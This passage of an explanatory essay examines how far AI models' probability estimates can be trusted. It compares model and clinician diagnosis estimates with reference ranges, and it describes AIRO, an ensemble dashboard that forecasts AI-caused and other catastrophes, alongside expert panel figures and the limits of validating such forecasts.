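The study shows that a company would approve more suppliers if it replaced its reviewers with these models and kept the same cut-off. Quantile matching could align the models' ratings with the professionals', but it would also reproduce any excess caution in the professionals' ratings.

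The opposite case is more worrying, because a model and a group of experts can agree and both be wrong. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, from 2023, compared a model's stated probabilities with those of 553 clinicians and with reference ranges for the cases. These are the median estimates before any test result:

| Case | Model | Clinicians | Reference range |
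|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 72% | 80% | 25% to 42% |
| Breast cancer | 1% | 5% | 0.2% to 0.3% |

For pneumonia, the model's estimate was at least 30 points too high, but it was within eight points of the clinicians' estimate, so someone who validated the model against clinicians alone would have approved it. For breast cancer, the model's estimate was a fifth of the clinicians', which made it look too low by their standard, but it was much closer to the reference range than theirs was.

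Models learn partly from what experts write, so they can learn the experts' mistakes too. Agreement between a model's ratings and experts' estimates is better evidence when the experts have been accurate on similar questions, or when they use information that the model's training text is unlikely to contain. For example, an engineer who has just inspected a plant's chlorine valves can provide a more independent check than one who relies on a safety manual that was in the training text.

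### AIRO's forecasts of catastrophe

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which launched in September 2026, differs from a token-probability rating. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes it as a dashboard of risk forecasts from an ensemble of four frontier models. The first ensemble consisted of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. According to the project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale every week. The ensemble forecast is the unweighted median of the models' probabilities.

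The questions specify an event and a date. A catastrophe means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. These were the forecasts on September 10, next to those from the institute's panel of experts, who answered similar questions in May and June:

| Event | AIRO | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
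| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

AIRO's forecasts pass some simple checks. They rise with time, and the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe is always below the chance of any catastrophe. Such checks don't apply to an average of digits from 1 to 5, because the average doesn't refer to an event that could include another.

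AIRO also handles severity more clearly. Its forecasts of smaller incidents count deaths, illness and economic damage together, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Like a rating, this combines different harms in one number, but AIRO states the exchange rate, which works out at $2.2 million per death, so readers can dispute that rate directly.

The main differences from the analyst's rating are these:

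| | AIRO | Token-probability rating of a facility |
|---|---|---|
| Event and date | In every question | Only if the analyst adds them to the prompt |
| Evidence | Sources that each model finds | The prompt and what the model learned in training |
| Number | A stated probability | An average of digits, weighted by their token probabilities |
| Reasons | A short rationale with sources | None |

Only the third row depends on using token probabilities. The analyst could define an accident and a five-year period, supply inspection reports, and read the probability of "Yes". That probability would still need calibrating, but it would at least refer to an event that could happen. Much of AIRO's advantage therefore comes from its questions and research.

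The main reason to trust AIRO is the forecasting ability of language models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, a model matched superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on ForecastBench in July 2026. This is the kind of proxy evidence Lorenz and Fritz require, and it is stronger than any available for an undefined 1-to-5 rating. But ForecastBench can score only questions whose answers are known, and no catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity has occurred in the period those questions cover. A model that is excellent at forecasting elections and share prices could therefore still be wrong about catastrophes by a factor of ten.

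Waiting to see what happens won't settle whether the ratings measure real-world risk either. AIRO's probability of no AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 is 99.53% and the experts' is 99.7%, so a period without one would hardly favour either forecast. Even for 2050, the probabilities are 94% and 98%. The four models' forecasts of a catastrophe by 2050 also vary, from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Closer agreement would do little to show that the forecasts are accurate, and the same applies to the 241 models whose estimates of existential risk centred on 10%.

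AIRO's forecasts of smaller incidents are easier to test. If the dashboard keeps its weekly forecasts, researchers could compare them with the cyberattacks and epidemics that happen. A close match would show that the models can estimate those harms, and would make their forecasts of larger ones somewhat more credible. The size of that gain would depend on whether large catastrophes have the same causes as small ones. The facility's analyst has to ask the same question about minor leaks.
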